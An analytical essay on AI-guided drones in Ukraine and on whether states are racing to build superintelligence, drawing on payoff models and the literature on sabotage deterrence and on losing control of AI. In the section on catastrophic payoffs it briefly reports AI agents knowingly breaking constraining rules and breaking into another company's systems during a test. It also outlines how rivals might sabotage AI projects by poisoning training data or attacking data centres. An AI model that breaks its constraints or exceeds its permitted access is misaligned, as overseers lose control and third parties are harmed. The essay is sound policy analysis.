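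A drone with a small onboard computer can finish an attack without a link to its pilot. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test near Kyiv of the Lupynis, a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew it by hand, picked out a moving car and waited for a red flash on his monitor to show that the computer had locked on. Then he let go of the controls and the drone flew itself to the car. The computer was trained on hours of combat footage to recognize vehicles and can take over for the last 500 metres, but a person still chooses the target.

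Suppose half of an army's drones reach the last stretch, jamming cuts the link to 60 per cent of those, and pilots hit the target with 80 per cent of the rest. The chance of a hit is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the army uses about six drones for each hit. If a computer that needs no link hits the target with 70 per cent of the drones that reach the last stretch, the chance is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the army uses about three drones for each hit, whether it is invading or defending.

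Some drones also avoid jamming by unwinding a fibre-optic cable behind them, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable can snag and limits the drone's range, but the pilot keeps control to the end of the flight. Ukrainian units would hardly have switched to cables in such numbers if they had wanted autonomy for its own sake.

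### How many drones, and how many with AI

The main recent production figures all come from Ukrainians. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelensky's total. RBC-Ukraine's *В этом году в Украине произвели 8-9 миллионов FPV-дронов* (2026) gives the FPV figures. LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026) covers the Geran, Russia's long-range attack drone, which began as a copy of the Iranian Shahed.

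| Drones | Number | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all kinds | 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million | Zelensky |
| Ukraine, FPV | 8–9 million in 2026 | Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament |
| Russia, FPV | 7.3 million planned for 2026 | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Russia, recent Geran models | about 5,800 a month | Ukrainian intelligence |

These numbers are rough. At 5,800 a month, Russia would make about 70,000 Gerans a year, but LB.ua also cites a Politico report that puts the current rate at 36,000 a year. Reporting also introduces errors. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) describes a nearly 3.7-fold rise in deliveries to the army, not in production. Ukraine also has a reason to stress the Russian threat because it needs foreign aid.

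Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in September that drones account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The share of drones that can finish an attack without a human pilot is much less certain. In 2024 Ukraine planned to buy about 10,000 drones with AI guidance, less than 1 per cent of its drone production that year. The defence ministry now says that hits with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026 (*Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*). This figure measures the growth in AI-guided hits but not their share of the total, so human pilots may still make most hits.

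The number will probably keep rising. In a recent Ukrainian trial, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Drones from six of the seven manufacturers hit the target at least twice in three attempts, and the ministry recommended buying from all six.

### Conquest or fear of NATO

People who think Russia invaded for conquest can cite President Vladimir Putin's statements and Russia's annexations. In July 2021 he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. In June 2022 he compared himself to Peter the Great, who he said had taken back Russian land. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and in September 2022 it claimed four more Ukrainian regions, including cities its army did not hold. In June 2024 Putin demanded the rest of those regions as a condition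 for a ceasefire.

The other account starts with NATO's declaration in 2008 that Ukraine and Georgia would one day join the alliance. Mearsheimer has blamed the conflict largely on this policy since 2014. NATO had already taken in most of Moscow's former allies, and Ukraine shares a long border with Russia across open country. Russian officials objected for years, and in December 2021, two months before the invasion, Russia proposed treaties that would have ruled out further enlargement and moved allied forces out of NATO's eastern members.

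Fear of NATO does not explain the annexations well. In 2022 Ukraine had no prospect of joining soon, and in talks that spring it offered to stay neutral in return for security guarantees, although people still dispute why the talks failed. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, Russia's land border with the alliance more than doubled, yet Russia kept most of its army in Ukraine. Those who think fear drove Russia can answer that it had no troops to spare, that it has since begun to enlarge its bases near Finland, and that Ukraine matters far more to its defence than Finland does. Explaining the war as conquest is also difficult, because Russian officials were warning against Ukrainian membership years before Russia annexed any Ukrainian territory.

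Glaser's view that Russia is probably both greedy and insecure seems the best reading. The evidence for greed is stronger, because Russia sacrificed a lot to annex land, and doing so went well beyond what it needed to keep Ukraine out of NATO. Russia's fear may still be sincere, for the reasons Pomeroy gives.

### What the weapons are for

Battlefield losses are enough to explain why a Russian unit wants a drone that jammers can't stop, without either account. Firsov says that Russian infantry used to attack in groups of 30 to 50 men and now attack in groups of two to four, because Ukrainian drones can see and catch almost anyone. An army with such losses will look for any way to hit the enemy's vehicles and drone crews more reliably. It wants the weapon in order to stop losing men and equipment, even if it is fighting the war to gain land.

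This should not reassure Ukrainians, since a weapon that Russia adopts to cut its losses still helps it take their territory. But the weapon is weak evidence of Russia's aims, since nearly every army in such a war would want it, and the annexations are much better evidence.

Long-range drones differ in that much of their use has little to do with losses at the front. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence calls this year's Russian order for more than 100,000 drones a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defence. *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) attributes that spending figure, for next year, to Zelensky. The jet-powered Geran-4, which Russia first used in May 2026, can recognize ground targets on its final approach. Russia has sent Gerans against cities and power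 stations far behind the front, which suits a state trying to force another to submit. But Ukraine also strikes deep inside Russia to weaken the invasion at its source, so a state's choice of targets is better evidence of its motive than the range of its drones.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, explained Ukraine's reason for using AI to NPR. If the Russians let AI make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to do so in defence, he said, Ukraine will lose and will then be in no position to argue about the ethics of AI. In the game of arming and restraint, he puts almost no value on being the only side to hold back, so he would need to be nearly certain that Russia would hold back before he supported Ukraine doing so. He sells the drones, but he would probably make the same argument if he didn't, and a Russian manufacturer could make it about Ukraine.

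Azhnyuk's argument also supports giving drones more autonomy than his current ones have. He contrasts machines that decide in microseconds with people who take minutes, hours or days, and that is a reason to let the machine choose the target as well as fly to it. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year. One of the experts UNN consulted expects armies to keep human operators for longer, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong and threaten friendly troops or civilians. That danger may restrain armies more than the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have.

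### The joiners

Other governments have bought or built autonomous drones after seeing what they can do in Ukraine. Few are doing so in response to Ukraine's or Russia's arsenal, the way Britain expanded its navy in response to Germany's. Each has its own potential enemy in mind or wants to support its own industry.

Britain gives both security and economic reasons for developing AI drones. It is the first foreign country to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which hold drone footage with more than six million detections of tanks, infantry, aircraft and other objects. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*, ministers invite up to 12 companies to train models on the data so that groups of drones can keep working without communications or satellite navigation. The Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, says the aim is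 to deter enemies and make Britain safer. The ministry also hopes that AI will help to "reindustrialise Britain".

Wanting factories can keep a programme going after the threat has faded, though it is not a power motive in the sense of wanting to take something from another state. A government would probably list every respectable reason it has in a press release, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

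Taiwan wants drones because it fears a Chinese invasion. In 2025 its defence ministry announced plans to buy nearly 50,000 over two years, and the government wants Taiwanese firms to be able to make 180,000 a year by 2028. President Lai Ching-te also hopes to make Taiwan a centre of drone supply for other democracies. This industrial aim partly serves the military one, because Taiwan would need its own factories if a Chinese fleet cut off the island.

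The Pentagon has ordered 1,320 strike drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones under a programme called Drone Dominance, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). At Firsov's rate, Ukraine makes that many FPV drones in about an hour and a half. An order this small looks more like an attempt to learn from the product than a bid for superiority, despite the programme's name.

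On 1 July 2026, Ukraine issued its first licence to export finished combat drones, to the US Army. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) reports that Japan has signed a contract for drones from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and that Denmark may build them on its own territory. Both countries have potential enemies nearby, but the deals alone don't show why they signed.

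The war has also given foreign firms an opportunity. Fedorov said in May, after meeting the head of the American software company Palantir, that partners could train their AI models on real data from a modern war while Ukraine got new systems faster. The Insider's *General AI* (2026), which quotes him, calls Ukraine the largest testing ground for military AI. The defence ministry counts more than 200 Ukrainian companies that make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). Many of them will need foreign customers if the war ends, and they will then have a financial interest in other countries' fears, as American contractors did during the Cold War.

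### Smaller wars and great-power competition

Most research on AI and war deals with great powers fighting each other. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask instead whether other wars could make a great-power war more likely as AI improves. They include wars in which only one side is a great power, such as the one in Ukraine. One of their models multiplies three quantities:

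chance of great-power war = E × C × W

C is the usual rate of crises between great powers, and W is the chance that a crisis leads to war. E is the effect of smaller wars, and it equals 1 if they make no difference. For illustration, if C were 10 per cent a year and W 5 per cent, the yearly chance of war would be 0.5 per cent, and an E of 1.2 would raise it to 0.6 per cent. Kempkey and her colleagues judge only whether E is likely to rise above 1, not by how much.

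Smaller wars almost certainly speed the development and spread of military AI. Russia's Lancet drones carry Nvidia computers that recognize targets at the end of the flight, and Ukraine's Avengers system searches drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Engineers have cut development cycles from years to months. Other countries also learn from the war. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iran gets its designs back from Ukraine with improvements that later reach the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

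Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that the next step in the argument, from faster development to a greater risk of war between great powers, is much weaker. If leaders come to think that AI favours attack, they may want to strike before their rivals do. Faster weapons also leave less time to think in a crisis, and races have been most dangerous between established rivals such as the United States and China. But Kempkey and colleagues also note that the war in Ukraine may favour defence, that Scharre doubts there is an AI arms race at all, and that arms races do not reliably cause wars. Much of the spending on autonomous systems may also have little to do with any particular war. They call the increase in the risk of great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

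The war in Ukraine probably affected how soon states adopted autonomous drones, and which kinds, more than whether they wanted them. The doubt about spending is serious, since the United States would have had reasons for Replicator without the war. But the British data agreement and the Pentagon's order for Ukrainian drones resulted directly from it.

### Cheap drones and the defence

In Ukraine, cheap drones seem to have shifted the offence-defence balance towards defence. Kempkey and colleagues point out that massed armoured attacks now bring ruinous losses because cheap drones and sensors cover the whole battlefield. Russian assault groups have shrunk, which is consistent with this. However, mines, artillery and shortages of men also slowed both armies, and Russian infantry still gained ground through much of 2024 and 2025.

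An advantage for defence helps whoever holds the land, including an invader. When Ukraine tried to retake the south in 2023, Russian minefields, helicopters and drones stopped its armour. A greedy state might therefore hope to seize territory before its victim's drones are ready, then use its own drones to keep it. A state that arms from fear needs its soldiers to have drones before an invasion starts.

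If such a state can manage that, the outlook is fairly good. In Fearon's model, rivals stop arming sooner when an attacker needs a larger advantage. If drones raise the advantage an attacker needs, states that arm out of fear can be safe with smaller arsenals and have less reason to build forces that alarm each other. A rival that wants territory may still object, as Glaser expects China to do over Taiwan.

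Drones differ from the weapons in Fearon's model, which carry over from one period to the next. Armies use up drones by the thousand, and a design that works in spring may fail by autumn because the enemy has changed its jamming. In peacetime a sensible government would keep a modest stock and the factories to make many more. Its neighbours would then have to judge its strength by its factories. That would be hard, because many of the factories could also make civilian drones, and the uncertainty could lead the neighbours to build larger arsenals.

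The long-range drones also weaken the case that cheap drones favour defence. They don't take territory, but they let a state damage its enemy's cities and industry without first defeating its army. A government that fears this kind of attack may want long-range drones of its own, to retaliate or to hit its enemy's factories, and those drones would threaten all its neighbours. Autonomy could also help attackers on the ground, for example if large groups of drones became able to find and destroy a defender's drone crews before an assault. The war so far is good evidence about cheap drones steered mostly by people, but weaker evidence about more autonomous ones.

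### Middle powers and the choice of a side

Many of the states joining the race are middle powers. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that the metaphor of a race between the United States and China harms them, because it makes a country's interest in AI look like a choice between two sides when its prosperity depends on supply chains that run through both. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components. The essay advises governments to find out where they depend on foreign suppliers, support open-source models and use public purchasing to help domestic firms. Vietnam, for instance, has a large national technology company, research on Vietnamese-language models and partnerships abroad.

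This economic advice fits some countries better than others. Taiwan can't treat China as one supplier among several, and a Polish government that fears Russia has good reason to stay close to the United States. But Ukrainian drone manufacturers, like Russian ones, have relied heavily on Chinese parts, even though China is Russia's most important partner. A government that cut off trade with China to join an American camp could find it harder to build drones for its own defence.

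Fear of one neighbour also doesn't oblige a state to join every competition between the great powers. Denmark could build Ukrainian drones because it fears Russia and still buy or share civilian AI wherever it liked. Britain seems to want some of this freedom. It describes its access to Ukrainian data as a way to strengthen "sovereign capability", but it has also begun work on an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. Its freedom will depend partly on Washington, which controls exports of the best chips and can attach conditions to them.

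## The race to build superintelligence first

A better drone gives an army a modest advantage, and its enemy can usually copy the design within months. Some people expect a much larger and more lasting advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. They think it could arrive soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would only match people, because AI could then take over the research that improves AI. The first state to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on every rival and keep that position.

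If the first state to build superintelligence can dominate the others, an ambitious state will try to be first, and so will a frightened one that only wants to avoid being dominated. Both would hire the same researchers, buy the same chips and keep the same secrets. A state that wants only protection can often settle for fewer ships or missiles than its rival, but it can't settle for second place in superintelligence if it thinks second place is worthless. A state's conduct after the threat had gone would show its motive, but the threat would go only once one state had won, too late for the losers to use the evidence.

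### Catastrophic payoffs

In the earlier game of arming and restraint, a security seeker put a value of 4 on joint restraint, 3 on being the only one to arm, 2 on both arming and 1 on holding back alone. Suppose that holding back alone now means falling permanently under a rival's control, and is worth −10. If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, the two choices are worth

holding back: 4q − 10(1 − q) = 14q − 10

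racing: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

The state should hold back only if q is at least 12/13, so it must be about 92 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too, up from 50 per cent before.

But the race may be as dangerous as losing it. If both states hurry, the winner may lose control of its AI, and an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the winner as much as the loser. If joint racing is also worth −10, the value of racing becomes

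racing: 3q − 10(1 − q) = 13q − 10

Holding back is now worth q more than racing, so it is the better choice whenever there is any chance that the rival will hold back too. If the rival races, the state gets −10 whatever it does, so its decision depends only on what it prefers when the rival holds back. A greedy state still races, because it would then rather be the only one with superintelligence.

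These values assume that a state racing alone keeps control of its AI. It would have more time to be careful, but it might still lose control. Let r be the chance that a racer loses control, whether or not anyone else is racing, and count that outcome as −10. Racing alone is then worth 3 − 13r to a security seeker and 4 − 14r to a greedy state. A greedy state values joint restraint at 3, so it prefers restraint to racing alone once r is above 1/14, or about 7 per cent. The table shows how sure each kind of state must be that its rival will hold back before it will hold back too.

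| Chance that a racer loses control | Security seeker | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | never holds back |
| 10% | 82% | 96% |
| 25% | 68% | 78% |
| 50% | 44% | 50% |
| 100% | any positive chance | any positive chance |

As the risk rises, the two kinds of state behave more alike, and a rival's motive matters less than its opinion of the risk. This is a problem if governments disagree about the risk. Suppose a cautious government thinks a racer has a 50 per cent chance of losing control, while its rival sees no danger and will certainly race. For the cautious government, holding back is worth −10 and racing is worth −4, so it will race too, even though it thinks the race is as likely as not to end in disaster.

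The payoffs are illustrative, but other models give similar results. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes a series of games about the race to AGI. When Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and AI with the wrong aims, he finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Nobody knows the value of r. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a review by Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The paper also cites newer evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, including reports on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. This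 evidence does not quantify the risk from superintelligence, but it makes it harder to assume that the risk is below 7 per cent.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states compete because they need to protect themselves, "not from a desire for dominance". Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. Their starting point is close to Mearsheimer's, but they think an open bid for supremacy would fail.

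"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an AI that does research about 100 times as fast as a person and runs in 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A rival state would fear two outcomes. The state building the AI might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Or it might keep control and use the AI to find hidden nuclear submarines, stop incoming missiles or destroy other countries' infrastructure. Either outcome would threaten the rival's survival, so it would have good reason to stop the project early.

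The rival could begin by spying, then quietly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground can take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in.

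One advantage of threatening sabotage is that a government can do it without knowing its rival's motive. Crowe had likewise wanted Britain to outbuild Germany whatever the Germans intended. But carrying out the threat could start a spiral. If a state racing out of fear lost a data centre to an attack, it would probably conclude that its fear had been justified. The saboteur's motive may be just as unclear, since it could be trying either to prevent any state from dominating or to clear the way for its own project.

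To keep sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of project, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article on the same proposal, they ask readers to imagine that China had the lead and to consider how the United States might reasonably respond. The exercise is useful for Americans who assume that China would accept an American lead more calmly than the United States would accept a Chinese one.

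They use the same argument against a government crash programme to build superintelligence. Satellites would easily spot its desert compound, and China would act before the Americans finished. A large share of the top researchers the project needed would also be Chinese nationals.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, does not find the threat of sabotage credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A few well-placed cyberattacks might still delay a project, but a delay of some months would not necessarily deter a state that expected to gain a permanent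 advantage.

### The case against racing from fear

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that racing would still be a mistake. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this and care above all about survival. Their analysis includes no greedy states. Even so, they think a race would expose the United States to war, loss of control of the AI and the end of its democracy.

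The race could lead to war by threatening nuclear deterrence. If American superintelligence could prevent China from retaliating with nuclear weapons, China would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was complete. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its progress secret, but the data centres would be enormous, and Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety. Preventing China from stealing the results would protect the American lead but give China more reason to attack.

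Katzke and Futerman argue that the larger the advantage a state could gain from AI, the greater the risk of losing control of it. If AI improves gradually, other states can keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. Only a very rapid jump would leave every rival behind, and it would also give researchers the least time to develop ways of controlling the result. In the game, a state has to be 92 per cent sure of its rival when falling behind is worth −10 and racers face no risk of losing control. If Katzke and Futerman are right, those two conditions are unlikely to occur together, although AI might improve very quickly and still do what its makers intended.

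Success would also create a danger at home, because the few people in charge of a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman point out that Americans who want to win the race usually say they want to protect liberal democracy. But a race would require speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say in who controlled the AI or what limits applied to it.

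They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" with the same structure as the Stag Hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, joint restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A state with these values should hold back if it sees at least a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will, far below 92 per cent. The threshold is lower largely because they think a state loses little by holding back alone rather than joining the race. If holding back alone were worth −10 instead of 0, the required chance would rise to 58 per cent.

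Another of their examples shows why a purely defensive state might race anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese control as bad as losing control. Racing therefore looks safer by 10 percentage points. But an agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would make stopping safer, even though the United States still could not be certain that China would not build one.

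Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is easier to reach because they assume that no state is greedy. A greedy state might prefer to race alone even if it trusted its rival to hold back. They could answer that such a state would also risk war and loss of control, and with the values in the table, a 10 per cent risk of losing control is enough to make it prefer joint restraint. But to hold back, it would have to be 96 per cent sure that its rival would too, so restraint between greedy states would need much better ways of verifying compliance.

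Rendall and colleagues add the risk of losing the race. At most one country can win, and they see no guarantee that it would be the United States. They also answer an argument for racing that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in June 2024. He wanted the United States to build a lead large enough to let it slow down at the critical moment and do more safety work. It could then use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime.

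Aschenbrenner's plan would suit a state that seeks security, and a large lead would allow more caution than a small one. But Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on China not attacking while the lead grows, and on China later accepting American terms or the United States disarming it with tolerable losses. The plan also depends on an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for safety. A government that always feared losing its lead might also never find the right moment to slow down.

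### Whether a lead could be decisive

All these arguments are weaker if superintelligence would not give anyone a decisive advantage. Fearon makes the best case for this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He thinks AGI, in which he includes superintelligence, is unlikely to let one state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one. To do that, it would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed the enemy's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence.

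A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the attack. If it depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37 per cent. The enemy could make the task harder by using decoys and by choosing its plans with private coin tosses, which no amount of intelligence would let an attacker predict.

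A perfect defence would face similar problems. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that could not get a missile through could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population about 7 per cent the size of America's, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its small nuclear arsenal. He thinks even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let its owner safely invade such a country.

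Fearon also thinks that racing makes little sense if one imagines AI with godlike powers. Nobody could hold a government that controlled such AI to account, so citizens would have no reason to trust even their own government with it. The logical policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. He takes this conclusion as a sign that unlimited speculation is a bad guide to policy.

Fearon's argument is convincing about plans that depend on today's missiles and submarines, but less so about superintelligence. He accepts that he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, and he takes no position on whether AI might threaten security on its own. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people guessing how a superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That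 comparison can't show that such an AI is possible, though, and Fearon's hard limits, such as the laws of physics, would apply to any machine.

A lead could also matter without being decisive. Fearon allows that better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If AI made existing nuclear forces more vulnerable, states would have to spend heavily to protect them and might be quicker to use them in a crisis. He worries more about AI helping small groups make biological weapons.

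Doubts about a decisive advantage also affect the risk of preventive attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider how a state might be tempted to go to war either to secure AGI's advantages for itself or to deny them to a rival. These reasons correspond to the power and security motives, though both might lead a state to bomb the same data centres first.

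Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would attack for the second reason under present conditions. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and many leaders would dismiss it as science fiction. The two leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. The danger could be greater because a race would increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and over which the two countries might fight anyway.

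If they are right, rivals are unlikely to attack over a slow or secret project. This makes war less likely than Katzke and Futerman fear, but it also makes the threat of sabotage a weaker deterrent to racing. The deterrence Hendrycks and colleagues describe works only if governments believe in superintelligence enough to attack a project and are calm enough to stop at sabotage.

Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, a government that thinks its rival will soon be able to carry one out may attack first. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows who is ahead, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because competition is already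 making companies cut corners on safety, and he thinks a faster race would make the consequences worse.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it. It would do this by making its AI systems more resilient and finding ways to counter an enemy's. In the game, this would make holding back alone less disastrous. If resilience raised the value of that outcome from −10 to −2, and racers faced no risk of losing control, a security seeker would need to be 80 per cent sure of its rival instead of 92 per cent. That is still a lot of confidence, but a state can improve its own defences without anyone else's agreement.

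### American talk of winning

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original project began out of fear of a German bomb, so the comparison suggests a security motive. But it also gave the United States a nuclear monopoly that lasted four years. Katzke and Futerman, writing a month after the commission's report, thought the recommendation had not yet had much effect on policy. Most American politicians wanted to keep a general lead in technology over China, which does not require racing to build superintelligence.

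The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. It says it is pursuing "global AI dominance" and wants to remove regulations that it thinks stand in the way. In September 2026, while playing down calls for a slowdown, President Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay ahead.

These statements suggest a power motive more than a security motive, because the speakers celebrate a lead and say little about a threat. But the evidence is weak. A president who feared Chinese superintelligence would also want to win, and would have reasons to sound confident to voters and investors. "AI" here also usually includes chips, exports and commercial products, so a promise to win at AI is not necessarily a promise to build superintelligence first.

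The American government has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Either the administration does not expect superintelligence soon, or it thinks the chips it lets China buy will not determine who builds it first.

Some Americans outside government have been more specific about the purpose of winning. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. His stated aim was to protect democracy, so he sought superiority for safety. But the plan would leave China and Russia permanently weaker. Katzke and Futerman cite it as a clear reason for both countries to worry,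 and neither could count on the coalition's good intentions lasting forever.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues write that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also find less secrecy and weaker control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who goes further, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

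China's published policy partly supports them. Its "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 concentrates on getting factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI. A state could pursue this kind of advantage for years without believing that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world. China also let DeepSeek and other companies give away some of their best models, which a state trying to protect its lead in a race for world domination would be unlikely to allow.

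There is some evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about it. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, presented AGI as a step towards superintelligence. A company's ambitions are not a government's, but American companies also announced that they wanted superintelligence before their government took much interest, and people rarely treat this as proof that the United States is not racing.

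Public silence is poor evidence that a government has no secret project. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China is racing, and that China would stay silent 60 per cent of the time if it were racing and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. Silence then lowers the estimate only to 40 per cent. The absence of a giant data centre would be better evidence, because Katzke and Futerman are probably right that a state could not easily hide one.

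A lack of chips could also explain much of China's behaviour. A government that wanted to race but could not get enough advanced chips might concentrate on cheap models and practical uses, and its aims might change as its supply improved. The evidence supports the view that China has not been running an all-out national race to superintelligence, but it does not support the stronger claim that China does not want one.

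Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it could feel compelled to start if the American claim that it is racing becomes widely accepted. In Huntington's terms, the United States would then be the initiator and China the joiner, although each would probably say it was responding to the other.

### Companies and the race story

Much of the lobbying that invokes a race with China comes from the technology industry. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company that wants government contracts, cheaper power for its data centres or fewer regulations can say it needs them to beat China. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that such companies promote the race for their own ends and have become powerful brokers in relations between the United States and China.

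Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats, as the US Air Force did with its high estimates of Soviet missiles. AI companies may be in an even stronger position to do so, since they build the technology and most officials depend on them to explain what it can do. Rendall and colleagues allow that some people who promote the race story believe it, while others may be inflating the threat deliberately.

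A claim can be true even if a company benefits from it, and companies in the industry have different interests. Nvidia makes money by selling chips to China, so it has argued against the export controls that a race would seem to require. Amodei has supported strict chip controls, which suits Anthropic's wish to stay ahead of Chinese competitors but also fits his stated fears about authoritarian governments. Outsiders need evidence from sources that do not benefit from the claims, such as independent counts of Chinese data centres and chips.

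The companies' influence also makes American motives harder to judge. The government may sincerely fear China because of what companies have told it, while the companies mainly want to sell their products or beat each other. Chinese officials would then see this mix of fear and commercial rivalry as a race for dominance. A promise from Washington to hold back would reassure China only if it also bound the companies.

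## Attempts to reassure rivals about AI

A government that builds AI only out of fear would like its rivals to know that, since they might then slow down too. Saying so achieves little, because a government seeking power would say the same. Gorbachev convinced most Western doubters by withdrawing tanks they could count and letting allied governments fall, but a state that gives up an AI capability can show its rivals much less evidence that it has done so.

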